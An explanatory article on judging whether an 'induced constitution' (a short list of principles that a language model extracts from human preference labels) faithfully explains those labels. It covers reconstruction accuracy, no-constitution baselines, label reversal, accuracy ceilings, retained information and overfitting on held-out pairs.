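# Judging whether an induced constitution faithfully explains the preferences behind it

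## What an induced constitution is and what it can claim to explain

An induced constitution is a short list of principles, in ordinary language, that a language model has extracted from a dataset of choices between AI responses. Developers use such choices, often tens of thousands of them, to train and rank language models, and nobody can read that many and form a clear idea of which qualities they favor. Five or ten principles would be far easier to inspect, but a list can fit the choices without explaining them.

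An induced constitution is derived from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks "Can you help me?" One response opens with "Sure, I guess I can help" and warns the user not to expect much effort. The other reads "Of course! How can I assist you?" The label marks the second response as preferred but gives no reason. That response is more polite, but it is also more enthusiastic, ends with a question, and is shorter, at seven words against sixteen. Any of these could have been the reason. In this case the reason is known, because the researchers built the pair to follow the rule that polite answers beat impolite ones and had a model write a deliberately rude reply. Labels from real people don't come with a known rule.

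The word "constitution" comes from constitutional AI, the training method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices become the preference labels for further training. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts from existing labels and looks for principles that would let a language model reproduce them.

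In constitutional AI, a principle helps cause each label, because the researchers include one of sixteen principles, chosen at random, in the prompt that produces the label. In inverse constitutional AI, the labels come first, and a principle found afterwards may have played no part in producing them.

### The objective and the algorithm

Findeis and colleagues state the problem as an optimisation:

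$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\ \text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ |c| \le n\ \}$$

Here *c* is a constitution, *p_o* is the set of original labels, and *p_M(c)* is the set of labels that a language model *M* gives to the same pairs with *c* in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two labels match. The maximum number of principles in the constitution is *n*, usually five in the experiments. The formula includes the labels and the model *M*, but has no term for the labellers' reasons.

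No one can search every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm approximates the optimum in five steps.

1. Generate. A language model reads one pair with its label and answers the question of why the annotator chose that response, in rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that". Each pair goes through two prompts by default. One of them tells the model that the selector was hunting for bad responses, because in early trials a single prompt rarely drew out rules about both good and bad traits.
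2. Cluster. Different pairs often yield nearly the same rule. The algorithm converts each rule into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together) and groups the neighbours.
3. Subsample. It keeps one rule from each cluster, at random.
4. Test. A language model reads each pair next to a batch of the surviving rules. For every rule it votes for one response or marks the rule as not applicable. The algorithm then compares the votes with the original labels.
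5. Filter. It discards rules that do not help to reproduce the labels, and rules relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

The ranking in the last step can place a broad principle above a more accurate one, because it subtracts incorrect votes from correct ones. A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its principle accuracy is the share of those pairs on which its vote matches the label. Its net score per hundred pairs is then coverage (in per cent) × (2 × accuracy − 1). Findeis and colleagues tested a set of principles on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models. The principle that favours the "overly lengthy" response had 97.1% coverage and 57.1% accuracy, for a net score of about 13.8. The principle that favours numbered lists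 had a higher accuracy of 62.3% but only 45.5% coverage, so it ranks lower, with a net score of about 11.2. This ranking is sensible if the aim is to reproduce labels, but it is a poor guide to how much either feature influenced the person who voted.

Testing and filtering provide almost all of the quality control. The generation step asks a model for a plausible reason after the choice has been made, which is also how one would produce post-hoc rationalisations (plausible reasons that did not cause the choice). When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw, agreement on one synthetic dataset fell from 86.7% to 51.7%, which is about chance.

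The order of the steps matters too. Kostolansky (2024), who independently chose the same name, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, for an MIT thesis, clustered the preference pairs first and then asked for a principle for each cluster. The clusters reflected the topics of the conversations rather than people's preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution.

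### Discoverer, annotator model, executor

Language models can fill three roles in this procedure, which Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. The discoverer proposes principles after seeing labelled pairs. The annotator model applies one principle to one pair and votes, or marks the principle as not applicable. The executor turns the whole constitution into a single verdict per pair. It can be a language model that reads the list and picks a winner (an LLM judge), or a simple majority vote over the principles.

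In ICAI, one model often fills all three roles, and its own preferences can influence the result in each. That influence is least visible in the executor role. Findeis and colleagues instruct their LLM judge to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise to choose at random. Yet they describe their standard prompt as relying on what the model has already learned about human preferences to fill gaps in the rules. They wrote a stricter prompt that forbids the model to follow its own opinion, for experiments where the differences between constitutions were small.

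Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision procedure, so the executor has to fill some gaps. If one principle favours correctness and another favours brevity, the list doesn't determine which takes priority when the correct answer is the longer one, so the choice depends on the executor. A good score therefore reflects both the constitution and its executor, and some of it may owe little to the wording of the principles.

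### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a constitution contains the principle "select the more concise response". A reader could interpret it in three ways, each needing different evidence.

An induced constitution that includes a principle about concision could be used to make three claims. The weakest, about prediction, is that an executor given the constitution reproduces the labels. The next, about reasons, is that concision influenced the people who labelled the data. The strongest, about a rule, is that some model, perhaps the one that produced the labels or one trained on them, follows the principle when it chooses, so that its choices change when only the concision of the responses changes.

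| Claim | What has to be true | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The list and its executor reproduce the labels | Reconstructing the labels; testing on new and shifted data |
| Reasons | The considerations on the list swayed the labellers | Comparing the principles with the reasons people had |
| Rule | A model's choices depend on what the list names, in the way it states | Testing whether a model acts on the principles |

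Two further checks, changing the annotator model and changing how the principles are combined, apply to all three rows. If the verdicts change when a different annotator model is given the same principles, the wording alone did not determine the predictions, so it can hardly be a full statement of a reason or a rule. Whether people can read and use the list is a separate question, because a constitution could be true without being useful.

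A constitution is faithful to the degree that the considerations it lists, combined as it states, are the ones that produced the preferences. Accurate prediction is only weak evidence of this, as even the synthetic data show. The dataset with "Can you help me?" was built on three rules, which were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers. The best constitution that Findeis and colleagues print for it favours a "positive and helpful tone", willingness, direct answers and, twice, accuracy. That is close to the three rules, though it never mentions politeness by name. The worst includes a principle that favours responses which are "concise and to the point". Concision was not one of the rules, but in the pair quoted earlier the polite answer was also the shorter one, and a discoverer cannot tell from that pair which of the two mattered.

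Human data are a harder case. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few features that a language model can describe. In a dataset called Community Alignment, a response that emphasised environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower, with length held constant. The principle "Reject the response that emphasises sustainability" would therefore predict preferences well. The obvious reading is that the labellers did not care about the environment.

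Movva and colleagues doubt it. Three quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, and the response pairs suggest a more ordinary explanation. In one pair, the user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response recommended a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one said to put sustainability first and consider renting or buying second-hand. The labellers probably marked the losing response down for not answering the question.

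That explanation is an inference from reading examples, and it may be incomplete. The same researchers found that the strength of the effect varied with the labellers' politics and country, which irrelevance alone would not obviously produce. So the reason remains partly a guess, even when we have measured the features, can read the pairs and know some facts about the labellers.

### What the authors say about causality

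Findeis and colleagues, who invented the method, acknowledge these limits, writing in their discussion of limitations that "we do not show causality". Their principles bring a language model's labels into line with the original ones, but the researchers cannot check whether the original labellers used those principles. Quite different constitutions may also fit the same data equally well. Their ethics statement warns against claiming that a constitution reconstructs anyone's true reasoning, and the software displays a similar warning whenever it generates one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later toolkit built on ICAI, is equally cautious. It defines a trait that the data "encourage" as one that correlates with the preferences, and states that the toolkit can establish neither causality nor intent.

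The disclaimer in the ethics statement goes further than it needs to when it says that no causal link between a constitution and a labeller's reasoning "can be proven". That seems right for a fixed file of labels from people who can no longer be asked. It is less clearly right when the labeller is still available, especially if the labeller is a model, because one can edit a response so that only the named feature changes and ask for the choice again. The limit comes from working with a finished dataset, and the check on whether a model acts on its principles is meant to overcome it.

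Correlations deserve attention even when their cause is unknown. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from human choices even if that feature didn't cause them. A model trained on Community Alignment could learn an aversion to sustainability that few of the dataset's labellers held, and apply it to prompts where sustainability matters.

### Faithful does not mean good

A constitution can accurately describe a preference that nobody should want to keep, and the standard example is a preference for longer answers. Findeis and colleagues derived six constitutions from the AlpacaEval dataset, which contains general instructions with human judgements of the responses. Three of the six included principles that favour verbose or redundant answers. The paper prints three of the constitutions, selected by how well each reproduced unseen labels. The best one opens with "Select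 the response that includes redundant information", while the worst of the six asks for a neutral and informative tone and no spelling errors. Someone who chose the constitution that sounded most creditable would therefore have chosen the one that reproduced the labels least well.

Other measurements also suggest that voters prefer long answers. *Feedback Forensics* scores traits from −1 to 1 by how widely they apply and how far they agree with the human votes beyond chance. On general arena data, verbosity scored 0.16, second only to structured formatting at 0.17, while concision scored −0.09. If length did sway the voters, a principle that favours long answers is faithful, whether or not the voters would admit to that preference.

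The word "redundant" still needs care because it is a criticism, and one of the two generation prompts encourages criticism by instructing the discoverer to look for bad traits. On the full set of 648 AlpacaEval pairs, with a smaller annotator model, a similar principle favouring redundant information applied to only 7.3% of pairs and matched the label on 44.7% of those, slightly worse than chance. The labellers may have liked detail, thoroughness or just more text, but it is much less certain that they liked redundancy itself.

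Refusals are a starker example than length. In data from Chatbot Arena (by then renamed LMArena), Movva and colleagues found that the largest effect was voters' preference against responses that refuse the user's request, which lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Where the feature was strongest, the refused request was typically for toxic or sexual material, and the voters chose the response that supplied it. No developer would put that principle into a constitution meant for training, but it appears to describe the votes correctly, and editing the list to look respectable would have hidden it. To repair the data, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model (a model that scores responses as the labellers would) on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose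 from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%.

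## Measuring how well the principles reproduce the labels

The most direct check on a constitution is to count how many of the original labels its executor reproduces. This count is simple to compute but easy to misinterpret, because much of a good score can come from the executor's own preferences or from a lucky choice of test pairs.

### Three measures and a ten-pair example

Clifford and colleagues define coverage and principle accuracy formally. Take *N* pairs, where *y_i* is the label on pair *i* and *v_i* is the annotator model's vote on that pair under a principle *P*, with N/A for "not applicable". Then:

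$$\text{coverage}(P)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i\neq \text{N/A}\}}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}(P)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i=y_i\}}{\#\{i: v_i\neq \text{N/A}\}}$$

Both describe one principle. Reconstruction accuracy describes the whole list together with its executor, whose verdict on pair *i* is *ŷ_i*:

$$\text{reconstruction accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i: \hat{y}_i=y_i\}}{N}$$

The executor has no N/A option, so it has to name a winner even on pairs about which the constitution is silent.

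Here are three principles and ten pairs. A plus is a vote for the response the labeller preferred, a minus is a vote against it, and a zero means the principle does not apply.

| Principle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 "more detailed" | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | 0 | 90% | 67% |
| P2 "more polite" | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 75% |
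| P3 "admits uncertainty" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | 40% | 75% |

P1 votes on nine of the ten pairs and matches six labels, so its accuracy is 6/9. P2 and P3 each vote on four pairs and match three, so P1 has the lowest accuracy of the three. However, P1 does best if each principle has to reproduce all ten labels by itself, with a coin toss wherever it does not apply. Its expected reconstruction accuracy is then ½ + coverage × (accuracy − ½), which is 65% for P1 and 60% for the other two. This formula puts principles in the same order as the ICAI ranking by correct minus incorrect votes, so that ranking is the right one for a constitution with a single principle.

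Coverage and accuracy are not enough for choosing principles once the list grows, because each is measured one principle at a time. P2 and P3 have identical scores, but two of P2's three correct votes are on pairs 1 and 6, which P1 already gets right. All of P3's correct votes are on pairs 7, 8 and 10, where P1 is wrong or casts no vote. P3 is therefore the better addition to a list that already contains P1, whatever rule later combines the votes.

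Clifford and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They tested a refinement of ICAI, called ICAI+, that discards weak candidate principles early and has the discoverer rewrite middling ones after seeing pairs that those principles label incorrectly. With DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on Chatbot Arena data, refinement raised the principles' mean coverage from 24.9% to 55.1% and their mean accuracy from 58.5% to 67.9%, but the LLM judge's reconstruction accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.7%. Averaged over all 18 combinations of dataset and model, reconstruction accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.5%.

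High accuracy is especially suspect when a principle covers very few pairs, because it could be right on all of them by chance. In the unrefined run with the same model on AlpacaEval, the median principle in the constitution covered 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs, and the median accuracy was 100%.

### What the judge would have scored anyway

LLM judges often pick the response people prefer without any instructions, because developers train these models on human preferences. If a judge reproduces 70% of the labels with a constitution in its prompt and 70% without one, the constitution has contributed nothing to the score. The relevant measure is the gain over this no-constitution baseline, with the same judge and the same pairs.

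Findeis and colleagues built three small datasets that show how much raw accuracy and gain can differ. Each has 30 pairs, ten for each of three planted rules. The aligned set uses rules that the model already favours, and the orthogonal set uses arbitrary ones. For the unaligned set, the researchers reversed the aligned labels. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout, and the figures are means over six runs with different random seeds.

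| Dataset | Planted rules | No constitution | With constitution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% | −8 |
| Orthogonal | Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% | +49 |
| Unaligned | The aligned rules, reversed | 0% | 84% | +84 |

With a constitution, the judge scored highest, at 92%, on the one dataset where the constitution lowered its accuracy. Ranking the three results by these scores alone would put them in the reverse order of how much the constitution helped.

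A bad list of principles can lower the score of even a judge that already tends to agree with the labels. When Findeis and colleagues filled the constitution with randomly drawn candidates instead of tested ones, the mean score on the aligned set fell to 69%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between seeds. Some of those lists evidently led the judge away from answers it would otherwise have got right, so a score near the baseline shows that a list is mostly harmless.

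A list of principles can be correct even if giving it to the judge does not improve agreement with the labels. A judge that already prefers polite answers will not agree with the labels more often when told to prefer them, even if politeness was what moved the labellers. Findeis and colleagues accept this, and consider the check most useful on preferences that the model does not share. But a lot of real preference data resemble the aligned set, where the model already shares the preferences, more than the other two sets. On such data the check can do little to distinguish a true list from an empty one.

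The tables in Clifford and colleagues don't include a judge without principles, so their averages of about 65% are hard to interpret. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, they report 64.1% for an ordinary constitution and 68.0% for a refined one. The larger ICAI run described below implies that GPT-4o with no constitution reproduces about 66% of AlpacaEval labels. The two papers use different test pairs and prompts, so this comparison is too rough to rely on, but it leaves open the possibility that those constitutions added almost nothing.

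### Reversing the labels

AlpacaEval was the main test on human labels. For each of six seeds, Findeis and colleagues used 65 pairs to derive a constitution and another 65 to test it, with GPT-4o in every role. The judge scored 68% on the original labels with a constitution and 73% without one. Findeis and colleagues describe this as approximately matching the baseline, which is fair given how small the test was.

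They then reversed every label and repeated the procedure. Now the judge scored 27% without a constitution and 66% with one. A larger run on all 648 pairs, half for deriving the list and half for testing, gave 34% and 61%. (GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, could not make use of the same constitutions, a result that belongs with the effects of changing the model.)

Gains of 39 and 27 points leave little doubt that the constitution leads GPT-4o to judgments it would not have made by itself, but they don't show how much information the constitution conveys. Reversing the labels changes only their direction, so someone who knew only that they were reversed could swap all of the judge's ordinary verdicts. Findeis and colleagues include this as a baseline, and it scores 72%, better than the constitution's 66%. In the larger run, swapping would give about 66%, compared with the constitution's 61%.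 A list that conveyed no more than "pick the worse response" could therefore account for the whole gain.

The paper's discussion suggests that a few principles opposed to the model's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses its judgement even on pairs that no principle covers. Leaving near-duplicate principles in the list raised the score on reversed AlpacaEval labels from 66% to 70%. This is expected if the list works mainly by reversing the judge's preferences, because duplicates add emphasis but hardly any new content. However, the difference is small compared with the spread between seeds, and I would not rest the argument on it.

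The orthogonal set does not have this weakness. Swapping all of the judge's verdicts on it yields only 62%, whereas the constitution reached 87%, so the principles must have contained something about cats, colours or ice cream. The score also rose with the number of principles, from 52% with one to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten, as expected if different principles supply different criteria. This is better evidence of specific content than the AlpacaEval result, although it comes from 30 artificial pairs that were used both to derive the constitutions and to score them.

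### How far chance could move the numbers

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given another score. If the true reconstruction accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent pairs, the 95% interval extends on either side by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 12 points with 65 pairs, 8 points with 128, and 5 points with 400. A score of 65% on 65 pairs is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 53%, hardly better than guessing, to 77%. Clifford and colleagues used test sets of 128 and 400 pairs.

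In a very small sample, a single pair can change the score noticeably. Findeis and colleagues also derived personal constitutions for individual Chatbot Arena users. For one user with 12 labelled pairs, the constitution raised the score from 83% to 93%, a difference of about one pair.

Comparing a constitution with its baseline is a little easier than these intervals suggest, because both are scored on the same pairs and only the pairs where their verdicts differ affect the gain. With 65 pairs, if the constitution changes one verdict in five, the interval on the gain is about 11 points either way. The four-point deficit on the original AlpacaEval labels is well inside that range. The gain on the reversed labels is far too large to be due to chance, even if the constitution changed most of the verdicts. Measuring a gain to within one point would take about 7,700 pairs, again assuming that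 one verdict in five changes.

Each seed can produce different candidate principles, a different final list and slightly different answers from the judge. Averaging over six runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of test pairs if every run uses the same ones.

The seeds in the AlpacaEval experiment seem to have shared a test set, although the paper describes a random selection for each seed. If each seed had drawn its own 65 test pairs, the no-constitution baseline should have varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points, but Findeis and colleagues report 1.2 points on the original labels and 1.6 on the reversed ones. If the seeds did share a test set, adding more of them would leave most of the 12-point uncertainty. The larger run, which had 324 test pairs, is consistent with this. On reversed labels, the baseline rose from 27% to 34% and the constitution's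 score fell from 66% to 61%.

The synthetic sets have a related weakness. Thirty pairs built from three rules are closer to three independent observations than to thirty, because a model that favors cats will get all ten cat pairs right. PairRM, an off-the-shelf reward model with no access to the planted rules, scored 73% on the orthogonal set, which Findeis and colleagues attribute to a chance preference.

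### The best score a list could reach

The maximum accuracy on human labels is below 100%, because people disagree and no list of principles can predict random choices. An accuracy of 65% is therefore better than it would be if 100% were possible.

AlpacaEval has four labellers for each pair. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice and broke ties at random, so even a perfect account of the labellers would match the label only half the time on tied pairs. If one pair in five were tied, the best achievable accuracy would be 90%.

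Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the limit tighter. Suppose two people who judge the same pair independently agree at a rate *a*. The best possible accuracy at predicting one person's choice lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the upper figure applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. If they agree on two pairs in three, the ceiling is between 67% and 79%, so reproducing 65% of the labels would be a very good result for a constitution. Without a measurement of agreement, nobody can tell whether the remaining 35% reflects flaws in the principles or disagreement among the labellers.

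When agreement is unknown, the accuracy of a black-box preference model can be used to estimate the ceiling. Such a model can use any regularity in the text because it doesn't have to be readable. Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, and it correctly predicted 68.6% of the held-out labels in Community Alignment. A version with 8 billion parameters reached 68.7%. Because nearly tripling the model's size raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, much of the remaining error is probably noise, or at least error that models of this kind can't remove.

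A black-box model's accuracy is a useful ceiling for a constitution's accuracy only if the model has had enough training data. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned PairRM on the same small sets of reversed AlpacaEval labels that the constitutions came from. It scored 38% in the small run and 50% in the larger one, well below the constitutions. Before fine-tuning, PairRM tended to score the opposite responses higher, and the sets had too few examples to reverse this, so its results were not a ceiling on what a constitution could capture.

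### How much of the predictable signal is readable

Once the ceiling on predictive performance is known, we can measure what share of the predictable part of the labels a short, readable account recovers. Movva and colleagues measured this share on five datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Their sparse autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active on any one pair. A logistic regression predicts the label from these features.

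Both models were measured by AUC. This is the probability that a model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column below is the readable features' improvement over 0.5, divided by the reward model's.

| Dataset | Readable features | Reward model | Share recovered |
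|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, but the variation between datasets matters more. Chatbot Arena votes are hard for any model to predict, and a handful of features recover nearly all the signal the reward model uses. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices for helpful and harmless answers, the reward model predicts well and the readable features miss most of the signal it uses. Some of that missing signal probably lies in how well a response suits its prompt, since the features come from the responses alone. When Movva and colleagues gave a less compressed model information about the interaction between prompt and response, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

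These shares probably overstate how well the written descriptions reproduce the labels. The regression uses each feature's numerical value, not the sentence describing it, and the sentences are imperfect. To test them, Movva and colleagues had a language model apply each description to 300 pairs and correlated its answers with the feature's values. The mean correlation over seven datasets was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset had a description that passed their significance test. An executor given only the descriptions would presumably recover less than 67%.

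The same paper compares its autoencoder features with ICAI principles, using the top ten from each method on each of five datasets and controlling for response length. Of the 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 ICAI principles. With both sets in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21, so each method found things that the other missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, ICAI did better in the joint regression, with eight significant principles to four features. Unlike reconstruction accuracy, counting significant predictors penalises repetition, but it doesn't measure how many labels a list would reproduce.

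Later work has found a much wider gap on other data. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports a score of 60.4 for the autoencoder method on preference-700K, a large mixed dataset, against 83.8 for a reward model divided into 20 specialised parts. That model's readable descriptions cover which conversations go to which part. They are useful, but they don't list the qualities of preferred responses.

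### Measuring retained information

Accuracy is also a flawed measure of explanation because it registers only whether the favoured answer changes. An account that raises a model's confidence in the correct label from 55% to 75% does not improve the score. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring information. It studies value profiles, which are similar to induced constitutions. Each profile is a short written description of one person's values that a language model infers from that person's ratings.

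The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes the profile.
2. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the decoder, to predict that person's other ratings from the profile.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the decoder on the same ratings with no information about the person.
4. They compare the two on people whose ratings neither copy saw in training.

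The comparison uses log loss, the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the actual rating). The information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

$$I(\text{profile}) = \text{loss}(\text{no information}) - \text{loss}(\text{profile})$$

In the example above, the increase from 55% to 75% is a gain of about 0.45 bits. The no-information model serves as the no-constitution baseline. It is a stricter baseline than an untrained judge because it has already learned how people in general rate each item.

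Sorensen and colleagues then give a decoder the person's raw ratings in place of the profile and compute the share of information that survives the summary:

$$\text{retained}=\frac{I(\text{profile})}{I(\text{raw ratings})}$$

The profiles retained over 70% on each of the four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The study also included chat preferences from PRISM, the task closest to an induced constitution, but with only about 8,000 ratings, the results were too noisy for a firm figure.

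The same ratio would work for a constitution. Computing it would require measuring the judge's log loss with no principles, with the constitution, and with the labelled pairs the discoverer worked from. Label noise limits how well the judge can predict labels from either the constitution or the raw pairs, so the ratio, unlike raw reconstruction accuracy, separates what the constitution lost from what was never predictable.

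Retained information still depends on both the encoder that writes the profile and the decoder that predicts labels from it. A fine-tuned decoder could in principle learn to exploit quirks of phrasing that a human reader would ignore, although Sorensen and colleagues found that their decoder's predictions shifted in interpretable ways with the meaning of the profile. On the toxicity dataset, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions significantly, but those written by two smaller Gemma models did not. A low score can therefore mean that the encoder poorly summarized preferences that a better model could have put into words.

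## Testing the principles on new and shifted data

A constitution usually scores better on the pairs that produced it than on others, because some of its principles can reflect accidents of those pairs. To find out how much of the score depends on such accidents, a tester applies the same principles to pairs that were not used to produce them. Harder tests also change the people, the dataset or the responses.

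### Keeping the test pairs out

The tester must set some pairs aside before discovery and keep them out of every step that uses labels: proposing, ranking and rewriting principles, and deciding how many to keep. The later steps are the easiest to forget, but trying ten versions of the list and reporting whichever did best on the test pairs inflates the score, even if the discoverer never saw those pairs. Pairs from one conversation or one labeller tend to resemble each other, so they belong on the same side of the split.

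Clifford and colleagues ran this procedure on three datasets. They used 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval, and 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs each from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In PRISM, people from many backgrounds judge conversations about values and controversial topics. The researchers used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. In each run, a single model proposed the principles, voted with them and acted as LLM judge, so there were 18 combinations of model and dataset.

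Ordinary ICAI produced 400 candidate principles per run, and clustering cut them to 100. A greedy procedure then built the constitution from an empty list, repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs, up to 30 principles.

The table gives mean accuracy over the 18 combinations. ICAI+ is the refined version of the method.

| Method | Executor | Training pairs | Test pairs | Loss |
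|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI | Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 8.8 |
| ICAI | LLM judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | 1.9 |
| ICAI+ | Majority vote | 70.2% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| ICAI+ | LLM judge | 67.2% | 65.5% | 1.7 |

With ordinary ICAI, the majority vote beats guessing by 19.5 points on the training pairs and by 10.7 on the test pairs. Nearly half of its advantage on the training pairs therefore came from fitting the training data.

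### How narrow principles inflate a score

The clearest case is the DeepSeek run on AlpacaEval, where the median principle covered about two training pairs. Its 30 principles averaged 88.0% accuracy on the training pairs and 59.4% on the test pairs. Median coverage on the test pairs was zero, so at least half of the principles applied to none of them.

A very narrow principle can easily get a good training record. The discoverer wrote it to explain the label on one pair, so it nearly always predicts that label correctly. If it applies to only one other pair, random guessing there would still give it a perfect record about half the time. One principle that GPT-4o-mini derived from PRISM favours the response that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures". It may correctly describe one user's choice, but it applies to almost no one else's.

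Selection makes the problem worse. If twenty narrow principles each correct two wrong verdicts, they raise training accuracy by 40 pairs out of 520, or 7.7 points. On new pairs they rarely vote, so the gain disappears. In the DeepSeek run, majority-vote accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 70.0% to 61.7%.

ICAI's usual 10% coverage minimum would have removed most of these principles, but Clifford and colleagues evidently did not apply it. Findeis and colleagues also treat a short list as a guard against overfitting. On Chatbot Arena, Clifford and colleagues found that majority-vote accuracy fell once the list exceeded 20 to 30 principles, because the weaker principles began to outvote the better ones.

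The greedy procedure overfits slightly. Clifford and colleagues compared it with ICAI's simpler ranking by correct minus incorrect votes. Greedy selection scored higher on the training pairs (70.5% against 66.8%) but slightly lower on the test pairs (61.5% against 62.7%). Accuracy can drop even more for executors that learn from the votes. With DeepSeek on PRISM, a set of decision trees fell from 80.4% on training pairs to 64.5% on test pairs.

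The LLM judge loses much less accuracy on the test pairs, but this is weak evidence that the principles generalise. In the DeepSeek run on AlpacaEval, the judge scored 67.3% on the training pairs and 68.0% on the test pairs with the same 30 principles. At least half of those principles had no bearing on any test pair, so they can hardly explain why the score held up. The judge's own preferences are a more likely reason, since a judge that ignored its constitution would show no loss apart from sampling error. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore reveals overfitting only when the executor depends on the principles, as a majority vote does.

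### Rewriting principles from their mistakes

ICAI+ tests its candidate principles on a calibration sample of up to 100 training pairs and never uses the test pairs.

1. The discoverer proposes candidates, as in ICAI.
2. The annotator model applies each candidate to the calibration pairs, one pair after another.
3. The algorithm drops candidates with very low coverage. Depending on the model, the minimum is 4% after 20 pairs or 2% after 50.
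4. Once a candidate has cast more than four votes, the algorithm drops it if its accuracy is below 55%.
5. If the accuracy lies between 55% and 65%, the discoverer sees examples that the principle got right and wrong, and rewrites it. The new version then has to pass the same tests. (One of the 18 combinations used slightly higher thresholds.)
6. The process ends when 50 principles have passed.

The filter is lenient towards rare principles. One that covers 3% of 100 calibration pairs gets only three votes, too few for the filter to test its accuracy.

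ICAI+ principles perform better both individually and in a majority vote. With majority voting, test accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, and the average over the six models improved on each of the three datasets. Rewriting principles seems to help beyond filtering them. Clifford and colleagues compared a majority vote of ten rewritten principles with one of ten principles that had passed the filter unchanged, and the rewritten ones were significantly more accurate.

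With the LLM judge, accuracy rose by only one point. The mean change was 3.1 points on AlpacaEval, 0.2 on Chatbot Arena and −0.4 on PRISM. The whole gain comes from AlpacaEval, which has only 128 test pairs, so 3.1 points is four pairs. The judge did no better with the refined principles on the two larger test sets, perhaps because it was already making sensible exceptions that the first version of the list left out.

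### When an exception is a discovery

The rewriting prompt instructs the discoverer to specialise the principle by adding conditions and exceptions that correct the errors and preserve the successes. This sometimes uncovers a real feature of the preferences. For example, people often like detail, but not when they have asked for a short answer. However, a language model can invent an exception to fit almost any small set of errors.

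Two principles from the AlpacaEval runs show the difference. One favours concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". A reader can check this exception from the prompt without knowing which response won, and it could apply to any topic. The other favours accurate, actionable instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus", in which case it favours accuracy. This exception changes almost nothing, since the principle already favours accuracy.

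A plausible exception still needs testing on held-out pairs. The tester compares the old and new versions of the principle, and only the pairs on which their votes differ are informative. If an exception changes the vote on 3% of pairs, a test set of 400 contains about twelve such cases. The probability of getting ten or more of the twelve right by luck is about 2%. A test set of 128 would contain about four, and the probability of getting even all four right by luck is about 6%. If dozens of rewritten principles are tested, several would pass by luck.

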